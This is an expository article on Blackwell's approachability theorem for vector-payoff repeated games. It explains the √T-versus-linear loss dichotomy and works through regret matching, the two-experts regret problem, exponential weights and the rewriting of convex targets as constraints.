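# Blackwell's approachability theorem: why the loss in a vector-payoff game grows either like √T or like T

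## The repeated game and what the theorem says

Blackwell's approachability theorem is a result in game theory about two players who repeatedly play the same game, in which each round produces a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score. One player, the learner, tries to steer the average of these vectors into a target set, while the opponent may do anything. When the target set is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (it includes the straight segment between any two of its points), the theorem gives an exact test of whether the learner can succeed. The American mathematician David Blackwell published it in 1956. Researchers in economics, statistics and machine learning still use it for problems in which someone must meet several demands at once without knowing what comes next.

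A delivery firm, for instance, might want to keep its average delay under ten minutes and its average fuel bill under some budget, whatever the daily traffic. Each day yields two numbers, and the firm can make up for a bad day later. Blackwell's theorem answers questions like whether the firm has a way of choosing routes that meets both targets.

### Moves, payoffs and the target

The learner has a finite list of moves, and so has the opponent. In each round both choose at the same moment, and the pair of moves (i, j) determines a payoff vector g(i, j) with d coordinates. Either player may randomise. A mixed action is a probability distribution over a player's moves: the learner's mixed action p puts probability p_i on move i, the opponent's mixed action q puts probability q_j on move j, and the expected payoff is

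g(p, q) = Σ p_i q_j g(i, j), summed over all pairs of moves.

This expression is linear in p for fixed q and linear in q for fixed p, and nearly all of the theory depends on this property.

If the players really roll dice, the payoff in a round is g(i, j) for the moves that came up, which is usually not equal to g(p, q). Over a long game the difference hardly matters. As Perchet (2018), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences*, showed, the average of the rolled payoffs and the average of the expected ones differ after T rounds by an amount of order 1/√T. Many recent papers therefore leave the dice out and let each player submit a mixed action directly, p_t for the learner and q_t for the opponent in round t. The average payoff after T rounds is then

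(1/T) · [g(p_1, q_1) + … + g(p_T, q_T)].

The learner wants this average to end up in or very near the target set S. The distance from a point to S is the length of the shortest straight line from the point to S. A strategy for the learner is a rule that maps the record of past rounds to the next mixed action. A guarantee must hold against every possible sequence of opponent actions, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the learner's strategy.

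A hyperplane is the set of points x that solve a single linear equation a·x = b. It is a line in two dimensions and a flat plane in three. A half-space is the set of points on or to one side of a hyperplane, given by a·x ≤ b. Half-spaces matter here because a closed convex set is exactly the intersection of all the half-spaces that contain it.

### One number per round

When the payoff is a single number, the theory is older than Blackwell. Suppose the learner pays the opponent the amount in this table, and so wants it to be small:

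| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays Top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Learner plays Bottom** | 1 | 2 |

A learner who always plays Top loses 3 a round to an opponent who plays Left, and one who always plays Bottom loses 2 a round to an opponent who plays Right. Mixing the two reduces the worst-case expected loss. If the learner plays Top with probability p, the expected loss is 1 + 2p against Left and 2 − 2p against Right, and both equal 3/2 at p = 1/4. The learner cannot guarantee a smaller expected loss, because an opponent who plays Left and Right with probability 1/2 each makes it 3/2 whether the learner plays Top or Bottom.

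John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game of this kind has such a balancing point, the value v of the game. By this result, the minimax theorem, the learner has one mixed action that keeps the expected payment at or below v whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has one that keeps it at or above v whatever the learner does. Dantzig (1956) published a new proof, *Constructive Proof of the Min-Max Theorem*, in the same issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics* as Blackwell's paper.

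The minimax theorem can be stated in terms of target sets. Lecture notes from Columbia University describe the value v as the point at which the learner can force the payoff into the set (−∞, v]. Suppose that for every opponent mixed action q the learner has a reply p, which may depend on q, that keeps the payment at or below some fixed number c. By the theorem, the learner then has a single p that does so against every q. In the table, this holds for every c ≥ 3/2. Seeing the opponent's mixed action before choosing therefore does not lower the payment the learner can guarantee.

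### Two numbers per round

This fails when payoffs are vectors. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives a small example. The learner picks a number x between 0 and 1, the opponent picks a number y between 0 and 1, and the payoff is the point (x, y) in the plane. The target is the diagonal, where the two coordinates are equal. (x and y can be read as the probabilities with which the two players show heads on a coin.) For every y the learner has a perfect reply, x = y, but no single x is good against every y. If the learner commits to x = 0.3, the payoff is on the diagonal only when the opponent also picks 0.3.

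So in a single round, the learner can have a good answer to each opponent action but no action that is good against all of them. Blackwell therefore requires only that the average payoff approach the target over many rounds, as *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) also explains.

The weaker goal is easy to meet on the diagonal. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) solve this sort of example by having the learner copy the opponent's previous move, so that x_{t+1} = y_t. The differences x_t − y_t over T rounds then sum to x_1 − y_T, because all the other terms cancel. This sum is at most 1 in size, so the two coordinates of the average payoff differ by at most 1/T.

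Copying works only because the learner sees the opponent's moves. In *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, Blackwell's doctoral student Melvin Katz proved that a learner who learns nothing about the opponent's past moves can reach a closed set only if some single mixed action of the learner has all its possible payoffs in that set. Repetition therefore gives a blind learner nothing beyond what one round allows. In the diagonal game, a blind learner's numbers x_1, …, x_T are the same whatever the opponent does. If they add up to X, the total difference is X against an opponent who always plays 0 and T − X against one who always plays 1. One of these is at least T/2, so against one of the two opponents the average payoff after T rounds is far from the diagonal.

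### Blackwell's statement

*An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956) introduced approachable and excludable sets, which Lehrer and Solan describe as the vector counterparts of the level a player can guarantee in a game with a single score.

A set is approachable if the learner has a strategy that brings the average payoff to it against every opponent. *Approachability with Constraints* (Fournier, Kuperwasser and colleagues, 2018) defines this precisely. The learner needs one strategy such that, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a round after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the average payoff stays within ε of the set in every later round. That round must be the same for all opponents, so no opponent can delay convergence for arbitrarily long.

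A set is excludable if, for some fixed distance δ > 0, the opponent has a strategy that makes the average payoff approach the region at least δ away from the set.

For a closed convex target set S, Blackwell's theorem is that S is approachable exactly when either of these two conditions holds, and that each condition implies the other:

- **Response condition.** For every opponent action q there is a learner action p with g(p, q) in S.
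- **Half-space condition.** For every half-space that contains S, there is one learner action p that keeps g(p, q) inside the half-space for all q.

If the conditions fail, S is excludable. A closed convex set is always one or the other.

The response condition is sufficient even though it lets the learner see q before choosing, which never happens in the game. The half-space condition helps explain why. When the learner only has to keep the payoff in one half-space a·x ≤ b, the game has a single score, a·g(p, q), so the minimax theorem applies. If the learner has a good reply to each q, it therefore has one action that is good against every q, but only for that half-space. Different half-spaces may require different actions, and the learner can use them all over a long game but not in a single round.

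In the diagonal game, for any half-space that contains the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), one of the actions x = 0 and x = 1 keeps the payoff inside it for every y. If the half-space consists of points whose first coordinate is at most the second, x = 0 works because 0 ≤ y. If the first coordinate must be at least the second, x = 1 works because y ≤ 1. No single x puts the payoff on the diagonal for every y, but the learner can push the average payoff back toward the diagonal from either side.

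In one dimension the target (−∞, c] is a half-space, and the equivalence of the two conditions is the minimax theorem. This explains the word "analog" in Blackwell's title.

Much of this was in Blackwell's 1956 paper. According to Abernethy and colleagues, its main theorem used the half-space condition, and the response version, which most people now quote, was essentially a corollary. Katz already cited the paper for the response version, stated as the requirement that S meet the set of payoffs available to the learner against each q. Perchet also credits Blackwell with a bound on the speed of convergence. If no payoff vector is longer than R, the expected distance from the average payoff to the target after T rounds is at most 2R/√T, which is 0.02 when R = 1 and T = 10,000.

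For closed sets that are not convex, Blackwell gave only a sufficient condition for approachability. For each possible payoff x outside the set, there must be a nearest point y of the set and a learner action that keeps the payoff on the far side of the hyperplane through y perpendicular to the segment from x to y. Fournier and colleagues credit Hou (1971) and Spinat (2002) with showing that a set is approachable only if it contains a set that meets Blackwell's condition. A nonconvex set can also be neither approachable nor excludable.

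### The theorem as a growth rate

Researchers who study learning algorithms usually ask how a total grows with the number of rounds, and they use a different form of the theorem. The version here is the one in *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2024), which describes the target by a collection of constraints. Each constraint u assigns a number u(p, q) to a pair of actions, is linear in each player's action up to a constant, and should be at most 0 on average. A collection of n constraints u_1, …, u_n forms a payoff vector with n coordinates, and the target is the negative orthant, the set of vectors with no positive coordinate. Every closed convex target can be rewritten in this way, as a later example with a disc in the plane illustrates.

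The approachability loss after T rounds is the largest total violation of any constraint:

L_T = max over u of [u(p_1, q_1) + … + u(p_T, q_T)].

The sum comes before the maximum, so the learner may break a constraint in one round and pay it back in another. Dividing by T gives the largest coordinate of the average payoff vector, and when that is positive it measures how far the average is from the target. (This distance looks only at the worst coordinate. The ordinary straight-line distance is never smaller than it and at most √n times as large, so the choice affects constants and not the growth in T.)

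With L_T taken against the worst sequence of opponent actions, the dichotomy reads:

- If the response condition holds, the learner has an algorithm with L_T = O(√T), meaning that L_T ≤ C√T for some constant C.
- If it fails, every algorithm has L_T = Ω(T), meaning that L_T ≥ cT for some constant c > 0 once T is large.

Take C = 1 and c = 0.1 to see how different these are.

| Rounds T | √T | Average violation √T / T | 0.1 T | Average violation 0.1 T / T |
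|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.1 |

After a hundred rounds, the total violation is about the same in both games. In the reachable game the total keeps growing, but the average violation shrinks like 1/√T, so the average payoff gets arbitrarily close to the target. In the unreachable game the average violation stays at 0.1. For a fixed game, the best achievable loss never grows at a rate between √T and T, such as T^0.75.

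The theorem gives a lower bound of Ω(T) on every algorithm's loss when the target is unreachable, and an upper bound of O(√T) on a good algorithm's loss when it is reachable. For some reachable targets, the loss can be much smaller than √T. For example, if the diagonal is written as the two constraints x − y ≤ 0 and y − x ≤ 0, the copying strategy has L_T ≤ 1 for every T. To compare reachable games, Dann and colleagues define a rate constant, the limit of the best achievable L_T divided by √T. This constant is 0 for the diagonal and positive for the problem of keeping up with the better of two advisers, which comes next.

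The mathematics behind the dichotomy is mostly Blackwell's. Multiplying the bound of order 1/√T on the distance by T gives L_T = O(√T), and excludability gives Ω(T) in the same way. The list of constraints, the loss L_T and the rate constant were added later. The newer form also fixes the number of rounds in advance and lets the learner's algorithm depend on it, whereas Blackwell asked for one strategy that works for an unlimited game. Dann and colleagues call the response condition itself "approachable", so their theorem is purely a claim about growth, while for Blackwell approachability was what had to be proved.

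### Why the test is useful

*Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) uses the theorem mostly to determine whether a sequential problem is feasible, which is probably the theorem's most common use. Someone with several goals writes them as a target set and checks the response condition, which involves a single round and an opponent whose action is already known. This avoids searching through all possible strategies for a game of any length.

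A positive answer also comes with a strategy. As Perchet describes it, in each round the learner finds the point of the target nearest to the current average payoff, takes the direction from that point to the average, and plays the action that solves the single-score game in that direction. When the answer is negative, the opponent can keep the average payoff away from the target by repeating one action.

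In 1956 James Hannan published the first algorithm whose total loss stays close to that of the best fixed action in hindsight. According to Abernethy and colleagues, Blackwell pointed out the same year that approachability yields an algorithm with essentially the same guarantee. Perchet singles out a later application by Kohlberg, who built on Blackwell's strategy to find optimal play for the less informed player in repeated games where one side has information the other lacks. More recent work applies the theorem to probability forecasts and to fairness requirements in machine learning.

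Even where the test applies, it can be hard to carry out. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that checking the response condition is NP-hard even when the target is a single point, which means that no fast general method is known and most computer scientists expect none. The test also assumes the worst about the opponent. *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (2026) calls the resulting guarantee overly restrictive in practice, because a real opponent may never use the actions that make a target unreachable. A learner who noticed this could aim for a smaller set than the theorem allows.

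## Regret against two experts: a reachable target that costs √T

A learner who hears several advisers every day would like to do nearly as well as the best of them, without knowing in advance which one that is. The literature calls the advisers experts, although they may just as well be computer models or fixed moves in a game. With two experts, the opponent picks a pair of losses q = (q1, q2) in each round, both between 0 (perfect) and 1 (as bad as possible). At the same moment the learner picks weights p = (p1, p2), which are not negative and add up to 1. The learner's loss is the weighted average

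p·q = p1 q1 + p2 q2.

The weights could be the shares of money the learner places with two fund managers, or the probabilities of following each expert.

After T rounds the learner compares the total loss with that of the better expert, and the excess is the regret. In terms of constraints,

u1 = p·q − q1 and u2 = p·q − q2.

The total of u1 over all rounds is the learner's regret against the first expert, and the total of u2 is the regret against the second. The approachability loss L_T is the larger of the two totals, so here it equals the regret. The target is the negative orthant, which is a quadrant of the plane.

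With two experts, the payoff vector has components u1 = −p2 d and u2 = p1 d, where d = q1 − q2 is the difference between the experts' losses. For example, weights (0.7, 0.3) and losses (0.2, 0.6) give d = −0.4 and a payoff of (0.12, −0.28). The learner's loss was 0.12 more than the first expert's and 0.28 less than the second's.

### A good reply to every loss, but no good fixed weights

The response condition holds because a learner who knew q could put all the weight on the expert with the smaller loss. The regret against that expert would then be 0 for the round, and the regret against the other would be 0 or negative. This works for every q, so the target is reachable by Blackwell's theorem.

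No fixed p keeps both regrets at or below zero for every q. Against losses (0, 1) the regret towards the first expert is p2, and against (1, 0) the regret towards the second is p1. These add up to 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. Equal weights are the best fixed choice, but they can still lose 1/2 per round to the better expert.

A learner who never finds out the losses therefore cannot reach the target. Katz proved that a blind learner can reach a closed set only if one fixed mixed action keeps the payoff inside it. In the proof, the average of the learner's moves stays in a bounded region, so it comes arbitrarily close to some mixed action p0 infinitely often. If p0 does not keep the payoff in the target, the opponent has an action q0 for which g(p0, q0) lies outside. When the opponent plays q0 in every round, the average payoff comes arbitrarily close to g(p0, q0) infinitely often, so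 it never settles in the target.

Katz also studied the opposite case, a learner who sees all the opponent's past moves but none of its own. This learner can still reach every closed convex set that satisfies the response condition, just like a learner who sees everything. This is expected in the experts problem, because a learner with a fixed rule for choosing weights can work out all its past weights from the record of losses.

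### Regret matching and the projection argument

Let r = (r1, r2) be the regrets towards the two experts so far, starting at (0, 0). Write r⁺ for the same pair with every negative number replaced by 0. The rule known as regret matching is to choose weights proportional to r⁺:

p1 = r1⁺ / (r1⁺ + r2⁺), p2 = r2⁺ / (r1⁺ + r2⁺).

If neither regret is positive, any weights work. If the regrets are 3 and 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Hart and Mas-Colell derived this rule from Blackwell's theorem in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*.

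The proof that it works follows the length of r⁺, which is the distance from r to the target quadrant. (The nearest point of the quadrant to r has 0 wherever r is positive and agrees with r elsewhere, so r⁺ is the arrow from the nearest point to r.) After a round with payoff u the regrets are r + u. In each coordinate, the positive part of r + u is no larger in size than r⁺ + u, because r is at most r⁺. Hence

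|(r + u)⁺|² ≤ |r⁺ + u|² = |r⁺|² + 2 r⁺·u + |u|².

The middle term on the right, the cross term, is 0. Since r⁺ is a multiple of p, it is enough to compute

p·u = p1 (p·q − q1) + p2 (p·q − q2) = p·q − p·q = 0,

where the second step uses p1 + p2 = 1. The last term is |u|² = d² (p1² + p2²), which is at most 1. So the squared length of r⁺ grows by at most 1 in each round, and after T rounds it is at most T. Neither regret can exceed the length of r⁺, so the regret is at most √T.

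The payoff u is at right angles to p whatever the opponent does. The opponent controls only the length of u and which of two opposite directions it takes. The learner points p along r⁺, so each new payoff pushes sideways and never straight away from the target. Similarly, a walker who takes T one-metre steps, each at right angles to the line back home, ends up √T metres from home by Pythagoras' theorem.

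### The same proof for any convex target

Nothing here depends much on experts. Take any closed convex target S that satisfies the half-space condition, and suppose that the payoffs and the target lie in a ball of radius R around the origin. Let x be the average payoff after t rounds, y the point of S nearest to x, and a = x − y. The half-space of points z with a·z ≤ a·y contains S, so the learner has an action that keeps the next payoff g in it, and plays that action. The new average x' satisfies

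(t + 1)² |x' − y|² = t² |x − y|² + 2t a·(g − y) + |g − y|².

The cross term is at most 0 because g lies in the half-space, and the last term is at most 4R². The distance from x' to S is at most |x' − y|. The square of (rounds × distance) therefore grows by at most 4R² per round, so after T rounds the distance is at most 2R/√T, which is Blackwell's bound. Kroer's *Blackwell Approachability and Regret Matching* (2020) presents Blackwell's proof in this form.

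The proof uses only bounded payoffs and the half-space condition. It makes no assumption about how the opponent chooses moves, and the learner need not know T. The response condition comes in only through the minimax theorem, which turns it into the half-space condition. Since L_T is at most T times the distance to the negative orthant, this proves the O(√T) half of the dichotomy. (Targets of other shapes first need rewriting as constraints, which the next section does for a disc.)

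With two experts, the half-spaces that contain the quadrant are those whose direction a has no negative coordinate. The action for direction a is a itself, scaled so that its coordinates add up to 1.

Other problems need a different list of constraints and a new action for each half-space, but the rest of the proof carries over. Hart and Mas-Colell wanted a stronger property than low regret. For each pair of moves j and k, their constraint compares the loss in the rounds when the player used j with the loss k would have brought in those same rounds. A direction a has one entry a(j, k) for each pair. If probability flows from j to k at the rate p_j a(j, k), the player chooses p so that the flow into each move equals the flow out. Such a p always exists, and it makes the cross term 0 for all losses. If all players choose their moves this way, the observed frequencies of their joint moves converge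 to the set of correlated equilibria. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint moves such that, if a mediator drew from it and privately recommended a move to each player, nobody would gain by playing something else.

### Six rounds by hand

Suppose the losses alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the learner uses regret matching, starting with equal weights.

| Round | Weights p | Losses q | Learner's loss | Regrets after the round | Squared length of r⁺ |
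|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| 6 | (0.75, 0.25) | (1, 0) | 0.75 | (1.25, 1.25) | 3.125 |

Each expert has lost 3 and the learner 4.25, so both regrets are 1.25. The proof allows up to √6, or about 2.45.

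After an even number of rounds, the two regrets are equal. If both are c, then two rounds later both are c + 1/(4c). The square of c therefore grows by a little more than 1/2 every two rounds, so after T rounds c is close to √T/2. After 10,000 rounds, the regret is about 50.

The learner does badly in the even rounds because the expert who has just done well is about to do badly. A learner who followed the current leader would have much more regret. Suppose the losses are (0.5, 0) in the first round and then alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0). From the second round on, the expert with the smaller total so far always takes the next loss of 1. The follower loses about T and each expert about T/2, so the regret is linear. Hart and Mas-Colell (1999), in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, note this weakness in fictitious play, the classical rule that always picks the action with the largest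 regret. In the proof, putting all the weight on the first expert makes the cross term 2 r2⁺ d, which the opponent can make large when r2 is large and positive.

Kroer describes a variant called regret matching+, which resets every negative regret to 0 after each round. The same proof gives the same bound, and Kroer calls the variant immensely useful in practice for solving games. On the six rounds above, it ends with a true regret of about 1.03, compared with 1.25 for regret matching.

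### A coin-flipping opponent

No learner can improve on √T by more than a constant factor. Suppose the opponent flips a fair coin in each round and chooses losses (1, 0) on heads and (0, 1) on tails. Whatever weights the learner has chosen, its expected loss is 1/2 per round, or T/2 in total.

The better expert does better than that by luck. If the coin shows heads H times, the experts lose H and T − H, and the smaller of these is T/2 − |2H − T|/2. The number |2H − T| is the distance from the starting point of a random walk that takes T steps of +1 or −1, and its average is close to √(2T/π). So the learner's expected regret is about half of this:

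√(T/(2π)) ≈ 0.4 √T.

This is an average over all sequences of coin flips, and some sequence must be at least as bad as the average, so every algorithm has a sequence of losses on which its regret is about 0.4√T or more. Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella (2022) make this precise for every T, with a shortfall of at most 0.6, in *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts*.

Their proof also shows when the regret grows. While one expert is ahead, the next flip is equally likely to widen or narrow the gap, so the expected regret does not change, however much weight the learner puts on the expert who is behind. It grows only when the experts are level, because the learner then loses 1/2 on average while one of the experts loses nothing and takes the lead. In 10,000 rounds the experts are level about 80 times, so the expected regret is about 40.

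The opponent needs fluctuations in the losses to force regret. If both experts lost 1/2 in every round, the learner would also lose 1/2 and have no regret. Hart and Mas-Colell similarly observe that if the other players keep drawing their moves from fixed distributions, chance errors of order 1/√t remain in the average after t rounds, so no procedure, including theirs, can guarantee faster convergence.

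The regret of the best algorithm thus lies between 0.4√T and √T, and the growth rate in the theorem is the right one for this game. (A later section covers reachable targets for which the loss stays bounded.)

### How much the choice of algorithm matters

In 1967 the information theorist Thomas Cover closed the gap between 0.4√T and √T for losses of 0 and 1. His algorithm has regret at most √(T/(2π)) + 0.5, so the coin-flipping opponent is essentially the worst one and the game's rate constant is 1/√(2π). *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2014) shows that the optimal regret is exactly half the random walk's expected distance from its starting point. For six rounds this is 15/16, or about 0.94, compared with 1.25 for regret matching in the table above.

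Cover's rule sets the weight on the trailing expert to the probability that a random walk over the remaining rounds would put that expert ahead, plus half the probability that it would end exactly level. If the gap is 50, the weight is about 24 per cent with 5,000 rounds to go and less than 0.0001 per cent with 100 to go. Cover computed the weights from a table with on the order of T² entries. Greenstreet and colleagues replaced the table with a formula based on the normal curve. Their version also handles losses between 0 and 1, with regret at most √(T/(2π)) + 1.3.

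The most popular algorithm is exponential weights, also known as Hedge or multiplicative weights. It gives expert i a weight proportional to e^(−η × total loss of i), where η > 0 is a step size that the learner sets using T. With n experts, its regret is at most √((T/2) ln n). According to Greenstreet and colleagues, an opponent can force its regret arbitrarily close to this bound for any fixed n as T grows, so its weakness with two experts is not due to a loose bound.

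The same goes for regret matching. Suppose the regrets are (c, 0) with c large. Losses of (1, 0) and then (0, 1) change them to (c + 1/(c + 1), 1/(c + 1)), which raises the square of the first regret by almost 2 in two rounds. An opponent who repeats these two losses, with an occasional extra (0, 1) to hold the second regret near 0, drives the regret close to √T.

One advantage of regret matching is that the learner need not know T. *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (Harvey, Liaw and colleagues, 2020) shows that the lowest regret a learner can guarantee at every time t at once is γ√t/2, where γ ≈ 1.307 is a constant from the theory of Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. That is about 0.65√t, compared with 0.4√T for a learner who knows T.

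| Two experts, T = 10,000 | Regret | Must the learner know T? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for every algorithm | about 40 | |
| Cover's algorithm | at most 40.4 | yes |
| Exponential weights | at most 59 | yes |
| Algorithm of Harvey and colleagues | at most 65 | no |
| Regret matching | at most 100 | no |

In a game of 10,000 rounds these are differences of less than 0.01 in the average loss per round.

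### Many experts and the effect of the norm

With n experts, regret matching works as before. The learner keeps n regrets and sets its weights proportional to the positive ones, and the cross term is still 0. But |u|² can now be as large as n − 1, for instance when the learner puts all the weight on an expert who loses 1 while the others lose 0. The proof then gives a regret of at most √((n − 1)T), which most authors round up to √(nT). Exponential weights guarantees a regret of at most √((T/2) ln n). For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the two bounds are about 3,160 and 186.

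The cause is that Blackwell's proof controls the Euclidean length of the regret vector, while the learner cares about the largest regret, which corresponds to the maximum norm. The Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of all the squared regrets, so many modest regrets can make it large. Suppose the opponent flips a separate fair coin for each of 1,000 experts in each of 10,000 rounds. If the learner weights the experts equally, about half the regrets end up positive, most of them modest. The largest is about 160, but the Euclidean length of the positive part is about 1,100. For large n, no choice of weights reduces this length by much, so it stays of order √(nT) even when the learner aims to keep it small.

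Exponential weights is what comes out of the projection argument when a smooth stand-in for the maximum replaces the Euclidean length. Let

F = (1/η) ln(e^(η r1) + … + e^(η rn)).

This is never less than the largest regret, and it starts at (ln n)/η because all the regrets start at 0. Its rate of change in the direction u is p·u, where p is the vector of weights proportional to e^(η ri), and that is again 0. Only a second-order term remains, and a standard inequality due to Hoeffding limits it to η/8 per round. After T rounds the largest regret is therefore at most

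(ln n)/η + ηT/8,

and the choice η = √(8 (ln n)/T) makes this equal to √((T/2) ln n).

Regret matching and exponential weights both turn the current regrets into a direction, then play the action that the half-space condition supplies for that direction. Regret matching uses the direction r⁺, and exponential weights uses the vector of exponentials. In *Refined Approachability Algorithms and Application to Regret Minimization with Global Costs*, Kwon (2020) builds a family of approachability algorithms this way, one for each of many notions of distance, and proves that Blackwell's original algorithm belongs to it. He remarks that people in online learning seldom want to minimise the Euclidean distance. Perchet (2015) had already applied exponential weights to approachability in *Exponential Weight Approachability, Applications to Calibration and Regret Minimization*, so that the bound depends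 on the logarithm of the number of coordinates instead of a power of it.

This matters most when there are very many constraints. *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2023) discusses swap regret, where the learner competes with every rule of the form "whenever you used expert i, use expert π(i) instead". Ten experts give 10¹⁰ such rules. A bound of √(10¹⁰ T) is useless until T passes ten billion, because the loss cannot exceed T. The natural logarithm of 10¹⁰ is only about 23, so in the maximum norm the bound is of order √(23T). Updating ten billion regrets in every round is still impractical, and the paper shows how to get the same guarantee while tracking far fewer numbers.

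Neither algorithm is exactly optimal for a small number of experts. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) lists values for up to five experts, and the best constants for long games follow from them. Each entry below is a multiple of √T.

| Experts | Best possible | Exponential weights | Projection proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
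| 3 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | between 1.62 and 1.86 | 1.86 | 31.6 |

For three, four and five experts, the strongest opponent refines the coin-flipper's strategy. In each round it ranks the experts by their totals so far, puts the first and third in one group and the rest in another, and flips a fair coin to decide which group takes the loss. Calder and Drenska proved that for six or more experts no fixed grouping by rank is optimal, even if the opponent draws the grouping at random from a fixed distribution. The strongest opponent must also consider the sizes of the gaps between the totals, and nobody has yet found its strategy or the exact constant.

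As the number of experts n grows, the best constant approaches √((ln n)/2), so exponential weights is nearly optimal. The disadvantage of not knowing T also disappears in this limit. Explicit lower bounds for finite games are weak. For n independent random walks of T steps, *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (2015) shows that the expected highest endpoint is at least 0.09√(T ln n) − 2√T. This bound has the right order of growth, but it is positive only when ln n is more than about 494.

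## A round target in the plane: rewriting any convex set as a negative orthant

In the experts problem, the target was already a quadrant, with one constraint for each expert. Most targets don't come with a list of constraints, and we can't read one off a disc because it has no flat sides.

A marker sits on a large table. In each round the learner chooses a vector p of length at most 1, the opponent simultaneously chooses a vector q of length at most ρ, and the marker moves by p + q. The learner wants the average movement per round to lie in the disc of radius r around the origin, so after T rounds the marker should be within about rT of its starting point.

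The actions here are points in a disc instead of probability distributions over a list of moves. The theorem still applies because Abernethy and colleagues state it for any closed, bounded and convex sets of actions and any payoff that is linear in each action up to a constant.

A learner who knew q could cancel any push of length up to 1, and could reduce a longer one to length |q| − 1 by pushing back with full strength. The response condition therefore holds exactly when ρ ≤ 1 + r. For larger ρ the target is unreachable and the loss grows linearly, so we assume ρ ≤ 1 + r from now on.

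A learner who must commit to a single push does worse. Whatever fixed p the learner chooses, the opponent can push in the same direction at full strength, which moves the marker by |p| + ρ. The best fixed choice is therefore p = 0, but the opponent can still push the marker out of the disc whenever ρ > r. With r = 1 and ρ = 2, the opponent can make this learner miss by 1 in every round, while a learner who sees q first never misses.

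### One constraint for each direction

For a vector v of length 1, the inner product v·x measures how far the point x lies in the direction v. A point belongs to the disc exactly when it lies no further than r in any direction, so the disc amounts to the constraints

u_v(p, q) = v·(p + q) − r ≤ 0, one for each direction v.

The push p = −v meets the constraint for v whatever the opponent does, because

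v·(−v + q) − r = −1 + v·q − r ≤ −1 + ρ − r ≤ 0.

For a general closed convex set S, the support function h_S(v) takes the place of r. It is the largest value of v·s over the points s of S, so for the disc it is r|v|. The constraints become u_v(p, q) = v·g(p, q) − h_S(v) ≤ 0. The largest violation is exactly the distance to the target:

dist(x, S) = max over |v| ≤ 1 of [v·x − h_S(v)].

To see why, let y be the point of S nearest to x. Since h_S(v) is at least v·y, the bracket is at most v·(x − y), which is at most |x − y|, so no v gives more than the distance. If x lies in S, the distance is 0 and v = 0 attains it. If x lies outside, the direction v = (x − y)/|x − y| gives exactly |x − y|, provided that no point of S lies further than y in that direction. Convexity guarantees this, because if some s in S did lie further, the whole segment from y to s would belong to S, and points on it near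 y would be closer to x than y is.

For a set that is not convex, the formula gives the distance to its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. If S consists of the two points (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the formula gives 0 for the origin, although the origin is at distance 1 from both points.

Here are some values of the bracket for the unit disc.

| Direction v | At x = (1.2, 1.6) | At x = (0.3, 0.4) |
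|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| (0, 1) | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | −0.5 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, 0) | −2.2 | −1.3 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Largest over all \|v\| ≤ 1 | 1 | 0 |

The point (1.2, 1.6) has length 2, so it lies 1 outside the disc. The direction from the origin to the point gives this distance. The point (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and lies inside.

Each column of the table shows part of an infinite vector with one coordinate for every v. The point x is in S exactly when this vector has no positive coordinate. Any game with a closed convex target can therefore be rewritten as one whose target is the negative orthant, but with infinitely many constraints.

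### What the short published proof passes over

Dann and colleagues give a half-page proof of this reduction in an appendix, for distances in any norm. The idea is right, but the statement needs a few corrections to be true.

They set the average distance to the target equal to the approachability loss. The loss, however, is a total. Writing x̄ for the average payoff, the sum of one constraint over all rounds is

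u_v(p_1, q_1) + … + u_v(p_T, q_T) = T · [v·x̄ − h_S(v)],

and taking the largest value over v gives L_T = T · dist(x̄, S). If the average movement after 100 rounds is (1.2, 1.6), the distance to the unit disc is 1 and the loss is 100. In their 2023 paper, Dann and colleagues write the same relation with the factor T in place.

The appendix also takes the maximum only over vectors of length exactly 1. This makes no difference for points outside S, but it gives −0.5 for (0.3, 0.4), and a distance can't be negative. Allowing v = 0, whose constraint 0 ≤ 0 always holds, fixes this. The choice hardly matters for the growth rate, since a learner with a negative total has met its target by a margin.

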